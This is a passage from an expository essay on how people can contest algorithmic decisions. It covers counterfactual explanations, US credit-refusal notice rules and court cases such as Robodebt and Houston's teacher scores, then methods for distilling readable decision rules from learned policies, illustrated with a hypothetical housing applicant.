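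This method has an advantage over a surrogate rule because the bank gets the counterfactual from the model that made the decision and can confirm it by running that model on the altered record. A counterfactual checked this way avoids Rudin's objection that a separate explanation may be false of the original model. The EU's Court of Justice has also suggested that telling a person how different data about them would have changed the result can be an adequate explanation.

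But the explanation is true of only one altered record. A complex model that would have approved an applicant earning £45,000 might still refuse her at £50,000. The explanation also assumes that nothing else changes. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more starts again at zero years with her employer, and if the model uses length of employment, it may refuse her again. The bank may also have retrained the model by then.

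For housing, advice of this kind can be perverse. Aldport could truthfully tell Marta that she would have received an offer if she had been to hospital four more times. She could not sensibly aim for that, but knowing it could help her if the city had failed to record some of her visits.

### Many answers to one refusal

The bank in the example could have given its applicant other answers that are equally true. All three of these changes bring her score to exactly 0.80:

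| Change | Distance if debt typically varies by £3,000 | Distance if it varies by £6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Debt falls to £2,500 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Income rises to £40,000 and debt falls to £7,500 | 1.83 | 1.42 |

The nearest counterfactual concerns the applicant's income when the bank uses the first scale for debt, and her debt when it uses the second. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, so the answer she receives depends on how the bank chose to measure distance.

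Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that many counterfactuals fit one decision. They recommend giving people several different ones and considering which facts a person can change. They leave the choice of distance measure to later work. Several counterfactuals would also let an applicant check more of her record, but with 200 inputs there are an enormous number of combinations, and somebody still has to select a few.

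That somebody is normally the operator, which may prefer an explanation that people are unlikely to dispute. It could give an entirely true explanation that mentions income, which the applicant supplied herself, but leaves out a doubtful entry bought from a data broker.

Counterfactuals therefore work best for checking particular facts. If the applicant actually earns £45,000, the letter shows her that the bank's figure is wrong and that the error decided her case. If all the figures are right, she has learned one way to qualify, but she cannot tell from it how the bank treats other people or whether its policy is defensible.

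### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

American law has long let lenders keep their models while requiring them to explain refusals. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* cites the reasons Congress gave for this requirement in 1976. Explanations would show refused applicants where their credit standing fell short and let them correct any wrong information behind the refusal.

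The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

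The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, fills in what counts as a reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It may not leave out a principal reason because the connection with credit looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must mention it.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.
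- No fixed number of reasons applies, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

The applicant therefore gets neither the model nor her score on each factor. The lender also has some freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which both identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

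The same refused borrower's income adds 0.30 to her score and her debt subtracts 0.20. If people who only just qualified earn £36,000 and owe £5,000 on average, their income adds 0.36 and their debt subtracts 0.10. Compared with them, she is 0.06 behind on income and 0.10 behind on debt, so debt is the main reason for her refusal. If applicants as a whole earn £40,000 and owe £9,000 on average, she is 0.10 behind them on income and 0.02 behind on debt, so income is the main reason. The lender can easily list both factors here, but when there are 200, the choice of comparison helps determine which four or so the applicant is told about.

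These methods suit a points table, where each factor has its own score. In a random forest, the effect of debt may depend on income, age of account and many other inputs, so there is no separate score for debt to compare. The lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, and different estimates can produce different lists. The lender must still describe the factors accurately, but an applicant with only the notice cannot tell whether it has done so.

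### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once advised lenders that the duty to give reasons applied equally to "black-box" models, including those that lenders did not understand well enough to comply (Circular 2022-03, as described by the law firm Venable, 2023). Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample notices only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

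The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. But the duty they interpreted comes from the act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not repeal it. Neither the regulation nor the commentary exempts complex models. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender still does not comply by ticking the nearest reason on the form if that was not the factor it used.

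The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21 according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups, even without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no change to refusal notices, and the commentary in force in August 2026 kept the requirements described above.

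The rule is now before a federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued on October 29. They challenge the same three changes, which do not include the notice duty.

The law on giving refused applicants reasons is much the same as it was in 2022, but applicants have lost the clearest official statement that it covers models nobody can interpret. It is less certain how firmly regulators will enforce the law. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's new framework for AI in banks fails to address the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*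 (2026).

### What the reasons let a person dispute

A list of reasons is most useful against factual errors. If the notice cites unpaid debts, an applicant who has none knows what to challenge. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps the applicant trace the error by requiring the lender to name the company that supplied any consumer report that contributed to the refusal (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, so the same wrong entry about late rent may be easier to trace in one case than in another.

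If Aldport sent notices of this kind, Marta's might list "length of homelessness" as a reason. That would lead her to the error about her hostel stay, but only if that factor were among the few listed. She would also not learn from the notice whether three more months would change the result.

If she suspected that the city had applied its policy wrongly, she would struggle to check, because the notice doesn't give the weights or threshold she would need to redo the calculation. The notice is also a poor basis for disputing the policy itself. The four-line tree shows that eviction lowers a family's priority, which a reader could not learn from a notice that lists "housing status". Even a thousand such notices might not reveal it, since none has to state whether the factor raised or lowered the family's priority.

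Unequal treatment of groups is even harder to detect, because each notice concerns one person. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices. An applicant may read "employment history" on her notice but cannot tell from it that this factor mostly excludes people like her. She would need figures on many applicants. Even then, Regulation B has stated since July 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for unequal effects alone.

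Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct it. Applicants will be able to find a wrong entry even if the bank did not count it among its principal reasons.

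## The view that justification and procedure matter more than the form of the model

A refused applicant can learn how the decision was made from a published rule or a list of reasons. Supporters of a third view think it matters more that she has a standard from outside the system against which the decision can be judged wrong, and someone with the power to reverse it. An operator could provide both or neither, whether it uses a complex model or a one-line rule.

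### Explaining a decision and justifying it

*A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), by the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, separates explaining a decision from justifying it, as Tajouri and colleagues do. An explanation can draw entirely on the system itself, but to justify a decision, the operator has to cite a norm that exists independently of the system and offer evidence that the decision meets it. A person who contests the decision argues that it breaks the norm.

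Aldport could explain its letter to Marta by telling her that the model put her at 31% and the threshold is 40%. That wouldn't justify the letter, because it would be true even if the model were worthless. To justify it, the city might cite a law that gives priority to the households most likely to end up on the street, and show that this happens less often to households scored near 31% than to those above 40%. Marta could answer that the law also protects families with children, or that the forecasts are too low for people who have stayed in hostels. She could make either argument without knowing how the model arrived at 31%.

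The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu conclude that contestability and procedural fairness depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. But an operator could abuse this test by choosing a standard of correctness that its system happens to meet. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, therefore uses the democratic ideal of public reason to limit which principles a justification may appeal to. Roughly, they must be principles that people with different values could all accept. For public bodies, legislation already sets much of the standard. A group of researchers and officials recommended in 2024 that the criteria in an automated system never displace those in the law (*Challenging the Machine*, Lawfare). Claimants could then raise any legally relevant fact that the system left out, such as the letter from Marta's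 landlord.

### What a right to contest can contain

Most American proposals for regulating AI concern whole systems, for example through audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. They classify such rights along two lines. A *contestation rule* fixes the details in advance, such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a *contestation standard* grants the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. A *procedural* right covers only the process, while a *substantive* right also includes grounds on which the person can win. In Aldport, the four combinations might look like this:

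| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Marta has 28 days to object, and the city has 14 days to reply. | The same deadlines apply, and the city must reverse any decision that used a wrong record. |
| Standard | Marta may contest the decision. | Marta may contest a decision that treats her household unfairly. |

The city could satisfy the procedural rule by sending 2,500 prompt refusals, because the rule gives Marta no ground for winning. It also lets the city design its own complaints process. European law is somewhat vague too. *Two Means to an End Goal* finds that the EU's data protection and digital services laws contain no guidelines for turning their provisions into concrete requirements for a system.

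*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) examines what people need in order to use such a right. It treats contesting as a social practice that people have to know how to do and others have to recognise as legitimate. It argues that the operator should have to prove that a decision was fair. It also considers how quality controllers and whistleblowers already challenge routines inside organisations, and counts refusing to use an AI system at all as one way of contesting it. Its evidence comes mainly from projects in which the researchers took part, including several years with developers of police software in Germany. The researchers acknowledge that most of these practices are so far easier to imagine or propose than to observe.

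Three court cases offer firmer evidence, because in each of them people had already tried to challenge a formula.

### Robodebt: a simple rule that broke the law

The income-averaging scheme that Vredenburgh uses as an example ran in Australia from about July 2015 to November 2019 and became known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme compared the averaged income from tax records with the income the person had reported, and the government declared a debt if the two differed and the person did not explain why.

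Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and she claims the benefit only for the fortnights without work.

| | Income per fortnight without work | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due for 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$200 | A$2,600 |

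She reported her income correctly and was entitled to all of the A$7,800 she received. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so the scheme would demand A$5,200 back.

Every fact in this calculation is right, including her yearly income of A$26,000, and the computer has applied its rule correctly. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the rule with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had raised this problem in late 2014. According to the royal commission report that the court quotes, the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The judge who approved an earlier settlement in 2021 thought the flaw should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers, since many welfare recipients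 do not earn a constant income (The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*).

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of about A$112 million from 2021.

Robodebt also shows the risk of relying on procedure, because a forum that can correct single decisions may still leave a bad rule in place for years. People could appeal to a tribunal with power to reverse their debts, and it rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept the scheme running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, while everyone else still had to disprove a debt that the government had no lawful basis for claiming.

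Supporters of explicit rules can fairly point out that this rule's simplicity made the error easy to prove with a few payslips and one division. But the case refutes the idea that a readable rule is enough. A similar method stayed in use for several years despite producing the same kind of error. Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used "income apportionment" when payslips did not line up with its reporting fortnights, which attributed earnings to days when people had not worked. According to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025), the agency stopped using the method in 2020, and the ombudsman found it unlawful three years later.

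### Houston: a score that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a "value-added" model, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils from the growth in the pupils' test scores. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), software from the company SAS compared the score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings.

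Suppose the software puts a teacher's pupils 1.5 points below the average. If the standard error is 0.76, her index is −1.97 and she is rated "below", but if it is 0.74, her index is −2.03 and she is rated "well below". The school board treated teachers at the bottom of this scale as ineffective, and in 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of ineffective teachers.

Anyone can do the division, but the two numbers that go into it came from software that SAS kept secret even from the district. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, and the new run could change other teachers' scores. The court concluded from this that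 one wrong score could affect every other, so a teacher would need the data behind all of them to check her own.

The court relied on an earlier case in which a federal agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples were destroyed. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director about the method, but they could not retest the samples, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Houston's teachers likewise had a general description of the method but no way to test their own result. The court reasoned that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that if a public body uses a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy. The district argued that a hearing officer was free to give the score little weight, but the court wrote that this "beggars belief" given the district's goals.

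The court let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial but rejected all their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The constitutional test is loose enough to let a government use an imprecise method, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The outside norm therefore did little to help the teachers, who got further by arguing that they could not check the calculation. Their success is a problem for the view that a justification can replace transparency, because the district had a reasonable case for the method as a whole but could not show that any particular teacher's score was right.

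The case never reached a verdict. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

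### Idaho: what disclosure made it possible to prove

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home, paid for by Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. In July 2011 the state changed the budget formula, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeal ruling, the notices gave the new amount but no reason.

The formula was close to a points table. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs. She could have checked the addition by hand, but this would not have shown whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to take off for age. That depended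 on the past records from which the state had derived its amounts.

The claimants examined the records during the lawsuit. The state had started with 3,512 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody or lacked essential information, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total, and one region was substantially under-represented. The state argued that 733 were enough for a statistically significant result. The court replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

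State officials themselves estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants. They also argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the court pointed out that this didn't help the people whose budgets were too small. The state had never checked how many of those people there were. Human review often changed the formula's result. When the state still let officials reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so the formula was probably wrong for a smaller share of all participants.

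The state had since abolished that reconsideration, and its appeals process had several faults:

- A manager could raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. If she refused, she gave no reasons.
- At the later hearing on a care plan, the hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.
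- The state did not allow participants to use their own assessment booklet as evidence, because a publisher held the copyright. An assessor had copied scores from the booklet by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Participants also needed help that the state did not pay for. Nearly 39% had no legal guardian. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that hearings usually lasted two to four hours. This supports the recent argument that a right to contest is worth little to people who do not know how to use it.

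The court held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, and that the ban on the booklet violated due process. It ordered the state to define "health and safety" in writing, find a suitable representative for every participant who appealed, and draw up plans to improve the formula and test it regularly. Under a partial settlement, participants and the public gained the right to inspect and copy the state's methods and models.

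The claimants won because they had both the records and a judge who could order changes. The records alone would not have changed the budgets, and the state's hearing officers could not have ordered the changes. But the claimants got the records through a lawsuit that had run for more than four years and cost over $400,000 in legal fees. Few people who dispute a benefit could do the same. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, says the state still has no fair replacement system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up work on one.

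### Whether a reviewer can do without a readable rule

Supporters of explicit rules can accept that people need norms and a forum, but still object that a reviewer who cannot read the policy understands it no better than the claimant does. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when people cannot understand how a public body's algorithm works, those it harms cannot challenge it effectively, and the officials who use it cannot notice when it goes wrong. The operator also loses the complaints that would have warned it of a fault. In Houston, for example, the district knew no more about a teacher's score than the teacher did, so even an independent hearing officer with full power to reverse a dismissal could not have told a correct score from a wrong one.

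One answer is that the reviewer can ignore the model and decide the case again under the norm. This works if the norm and the person's evidence are enough to settle it. The Australian tribunal needed only the law and a person's payslips, and would have needed nothing more if a neural network had calculated the debt. Idaho's managers could likewise judge from medical reports whether someone needed more care.

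Housing is harder, because Marta's claim has to be weighed against other households' claims. A reviewer who meets her may well decide that her need is great, but Aldport has too few flats, so the reviewer also has to know whether her need is greater than that of a family the model put at 41%. With the points table, the reviewer could score both households and see which line made the difference. With the learned model, the reviewer could correct Marta's file and run it again, which would resolve the problem with the hostel stay. But another run wouldn't help if her complaint is that the model gives too little weight to her children. The reviewer would then have to guess how far to move her up the list, and the family that lost its flat as a result would have had no hearing.

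## How a rule is extracted from a learned policy

To weigh Marta's claim against another household's, a reviewer needs a rule that can score both. If Aldport has only its learned model, someone has to extract that rule from it. Most methods do this by policy distillation. They differ in which cases they run through the model and how much weight they give each output. Researchers have tested most of these methods on video games and simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and only a few on data about people.

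### Asking the model about invented cases

The basic method dates from the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik use a neural network as an oracle, so a program can submit any case to it and get back a decision. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree from these decisions. It needs no access to the inside of the network, so it could work on Aldport's model too.

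Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as a tree grows. Aldport may have 20,000 past applications, but perhaps only 30 of them come from households with a court order, a child under five and a serious illness. A program that chooses its next question based on 30 cases will often choose badly. TREPAN generates additional, artificial households that meet the same three conditions and runs the model on them to get decisions. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

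TREPAN also decides which branch to extend first by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of Aldport's households reach one branch, with 10% disagreement, and 10% reach another, with 30% disagreement. The products are 0.04 and 0.03, so TREPAN extends the first branch. This gets the most overall agreement out of a short tree, but if the tree reaches its size limit at that point, the smaller group keeps the less accurate rule.

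Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions and tested them on heart disease, voting in the US Congress and two DNA problems. On the heart data, the network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly, compared with 81.8% for TREPAN's tree and 71.0% for a tree that a standard program learned directly from the patients' records. The extracted trees beat the directly learned ones on all four datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant on one of the DNA problems.

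The standard program in this comparison chose one question at a time. An optimal search like CORELS might have found as good a rule without the network, so the comparison doesn't establish that a city should train a complex model to copy a rule from it if it plans to switch the model off afterwards.

TREPAN invents households by drawing each fact separately, according to how common it is in the records, so it may create a household with no children and a child under five. The tree can then waste questions on households that cannot exist. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a later algorithm, TREPAC, which uses statistical theory to calculate how many cases and questions it needs to keep the error probably below a chosen limit. That limit applies to cases like those used to query the policy, which may not resemble the people on Aldport's list.

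### When one decision changes the next case

TREPAN treats every decision as separate, which suits a bank that decides once on a loan. But suppose Aldport reviews its list every month. A household that has to wait will have a different record at the next review, with a longer spell of homelessness and perhaps a hospital visit. A tree fitted to the model's past decisions is based only on the records those decisions led to, so its first mistake may lead to a record unlike any of them.

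Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly such mistakes can add up. Call everything known about a case when a decision is due its *state*. Let ε be the share of states in which the copy departs from the original, measured on the states that the original reaches. Let *J* be a policy's total expected cost over *T* decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Then

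*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(original) + *T*²ε,

and in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of *T*.

To see where the square comes from, suppose the tree has a 1% chance each month of making its first mistake on a household, and every later decision is then wrong too. The average household would get 2.8 wrong decisions over 24 months and 10.1 over 48 months, so doubling the period multiplies the mistakes by almost four. If a mistake did not affect later decisions, the averages would be 0.24 and 0.48.

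Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first fits a copy to the original's recorded decisions. It then runs the copy, records the states the copy reaches, and queries the original for the action it would take in each. It adds these answers to the earlier data, fits a new copy to all of it, and repeats. The copy thus gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the original's role to that of an expert who says whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

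With enough rounds and data, DAgger produces a copy for which

*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(original) + *uT*ε + a constant.

Here ε is the lowest average error that any single rule of the permitted form could achieve on all the states collected. *u* is the most that one departure from the original policy can add to the total cost if the original policy makes every later decision. If *u* stays small, the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But some mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a family that loses its home after one wrong refusal cannot get it back at the next monthly review. In such cases *u* can also grow with *T*, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of *T*.

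The proof also assumes a smooth measure of error, which ordinary decision trees do not have, so for them DAgger is sensible but has no guarantee. DAgger also requires letting the early, bad copies run. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and a Mario game, where a bad copy does no harm. Aldport could hardly let a draft tree allocate flats for two years to see which records result. It would need to simulate how households' circumstances develop, and the simulation could be wrong.

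### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

DAgger in its simplest form counts every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which uses the learned policy's *action values*. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*, if the learned policy makes every later decision. *V*(*s*) is the value of the policy's own choice. Each state then gets the weight

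*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is the most that a wrong action could cost there. Some methods of learning by trial and error produce action values anyway. For policies without them, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each action.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the learned policy through a number of episodes and record the states it reaches. From the second round on, run the latest tree instead.
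2. Ask the learned policy for its action in each state, and add the answers to the pool from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard program that adds one question at a time.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, compare all the trees on cross-validation and keep the best.

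Suppose a city fund reviews families who are behind on rent and either pays what they owe or waits. Each value below is the number of months a family is likely to keep its home over the next two years, minus a penalty for the money spent.

| State | Families | Value of paying | Value of waiting | Policy's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arrears, no court date | 60 | 20 | 21 | Wait | 1 |
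| Large arrears, no court date | 30 | 18 | 16 | Pay | 2 |
| Small arrears, court date | 10 | 17 | 5 | Pay | 12 |

The city wants a rule with a single question. "Pay if the arrears are large" matches the policy for 90 families, but loses 12 points for each of the ten with a court date, or 120 in total. "Pay if there is a court date" matches the policy for only 70 families, but loses 2 points for each of the other 30, or 60 in total.

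Plain copying chooses the first rule. VIPER multiplies the number of families in each row by the row's weight, which gives 60, 60 and 120, so about half of its training set comes from the third row. The first rule is wrong on half of this set and the second is wrong on a quarter. VIPER therefore chooses the second rule.

In the next round, the new tree makes the decisions. It leaves large arrears unpaid, and some of those families get a court date. The learned policy had always paid such families earlier, so its records contained nobody with both large arrears and a court date. VIPER records what the policy would do for these families and adds those decisions to the pool. The last tree need not be the best, because the mix of cases changes from round to round and no theorem guarantees that the trees improve. VIPER therefore compares all the trees at the end.

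Bastani and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which an extraction method that only counts agreements with the best policy would choose a worthless one. A player stands on a row of squares and earns the top prize by walking left and stepping down at one particular square. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy on every square but that one, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it reaches a prize at the other end that is only slightly smaller than the top one.

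The weights are only as good as the values used to compute them, and those values reflect whatever goal the operator chose. The 30 families with large arrears might well object to a rule that gives up two of their points each. The formula also compares the best action only with the worst. If three actions are worth 20, 19 and 3, the state has a weight of 17, even if the tree's only mistake is to choose the second action instead of the first.

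VIPER's results all come from games and control tasks. It needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and endings together) to play the video game Pong perfectly, whereas DAgger needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to keep a pole upright on a cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network. These trees are small enough for a computer to check, which was the purpose of the research, but most are too large to print in a letter. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which searches directly for the best small tree, reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

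One experiment shows how a person can find and fix a fault in an extracted rule. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and used a program to check whether it could ever lose. The check showed that if the ball started near the edge, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the extraction had introduced the fault. The researchers fixed it by adding one question at the top of the tree, then used the program to prove that the corrected tree never loses.

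### The forms a rule can take

The same policy can lead to quite different rules, depending on the form the operator allows.

| Form | Example for Aldport | Difficulty for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one fact per question | Has a court ordered eviction? | It grows long when one fact can make up for another. |
| Oblique tree | Is months homeless + 3 × children at least 9? | Each question needs a calculation. |
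| Set of rules with several permitted actions | No home and a child under five: offer a flat or a hostel place. | Somebody still has to choose between the actions. |
| Linear or points rule | Four points for having no home, two for a young child; offer at six. | A fact counts the same whatever the others are. |
| Short program | Add up the points, cap them at ten, then subtract two for a refused offer. | The order of the steps matters. |

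The oblique question replaces several ordinary ones, because a tree that tests one fact at a time would need a separate limit for families with no children, one child and two children. With the sum, Marta's seven months and two children give 13, so she passes. TREPAN can also shorten a tree by testing, for example, whether a household meets at least two of three conditions. This is the same as a points table with one point per condition and a pass mark of two.

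Rules can also be shorter if they don't have to pick a single action in every state. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, use action values to find states in which several actions are nearly equally good, and let a rule choose any of them. For the first 60 families in the rent example, paying is only one point worse than waiting. If the city treats a one-point difference as a tie, the single rule "pay everyone" covers all three rows. The method then adjusts the rules by running them. It was tested on a Mario game, where it doesn't matter which of two equally good jumps the character takes, but two applicants who get different answers under the same rule would expect a reason.

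For linear rules, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, start from Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. They group states by these values, find the boundary between the groups and fit a formula to it. For the pole on a cart, one of their rules chooses between pushing left and right by the sign of

−0.5 × position − 0.687 × speed − 1.09 × angle − turning speed − 0.018.

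Li and colleagues report that such formulas perform about as well as the networks they came from. They extracted formulas from three networks trained by different methods to do the same job, and the cart's position counts for about two and a half times as much in one formula as in another. The rule an operator publishes may therefore depend on which network it trained.

People can also write a formula by hand after studying a learned policy, as researchers did in an experiment on sharing money. A computer can instead search for short programs, but Bastani and colleagues point out that the programs from one earlier attempt did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole.

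None of these forms guarantees a readable rule. The larger trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 4,200 branching points each. The inputs can also be obscure. In *ReShap* (2026), the trees for video games use 16 features that a neural network extracted from the screen, with names like F1 and F2. Marta could check how many months she has been homeless, but not the value of a feature like F2. *ReShap* also prints only the top three levels of each tree, for legibility, but the agreement and scores it reports are for the full tree, so an operator that did this would publish a different rule from the one it tested.

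### Training the rule itself

A computer can also look for a good rule directly instead of copying a policy. A tree is awkward to train by trial and error because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect but sometimes reverses a decision. The usual training methods rely on gradual effects to determine the direction of each adjustment. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SYMPOL that avoids this problem. It uses an ordinary tree to make decisions but calculates the adjustments as if the thresholds were smooth. A neural network helps estimate values during training but is not part of the finished rule.

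Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from neural networks. They measured the loss as the difference between the trained policy's reward and the finished rule's reward, divided by the spread of the results. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large difference. The loss was 3.4 for distilled trees five questions deep and 2.5 for trees eight deep. For SYMPOL it was about zero, because the tree it trains is the finished rule. The average rewards on four control tasks, where higher is better, show what this means:

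| Task | Neural network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Car on a hill | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Lunar landing | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

SYMPOL's trees had about 51 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the distilled trees. Distillation did not hurt performance on the car task but hurt it severely on the pendulum task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives a likely reason, which is that a distilled tree performs badly when no tree of the permitted kind can approximate the original policy well. Direct training avoids this problem because it searches for a policy that a small tree can carry out. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that distillation is easy in some simple grid games, where nothing is random and simple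 rules determine what follows each move.

SYMPOL's tree loses nothing between training and use, but in the lunar landing task it lands far worse than the network. Direct training also cannot describe a model already in use. It can give Aldport a replacement rule, but if the city keeps its model, the city still needs some form of copying to produce a surrogate.

Marton and colleagues also found a fault by reading one of their trees. In a grid game, the tree controlled a character that had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the tree solved the game every time. From the tree's questions, the researchers could see that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the character got stuck, as did characters controlled by unreadable policies. The researchers then trained a new tree on varied layouts, and it learned to find the goal.

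### Shorter trees and rules for amounts

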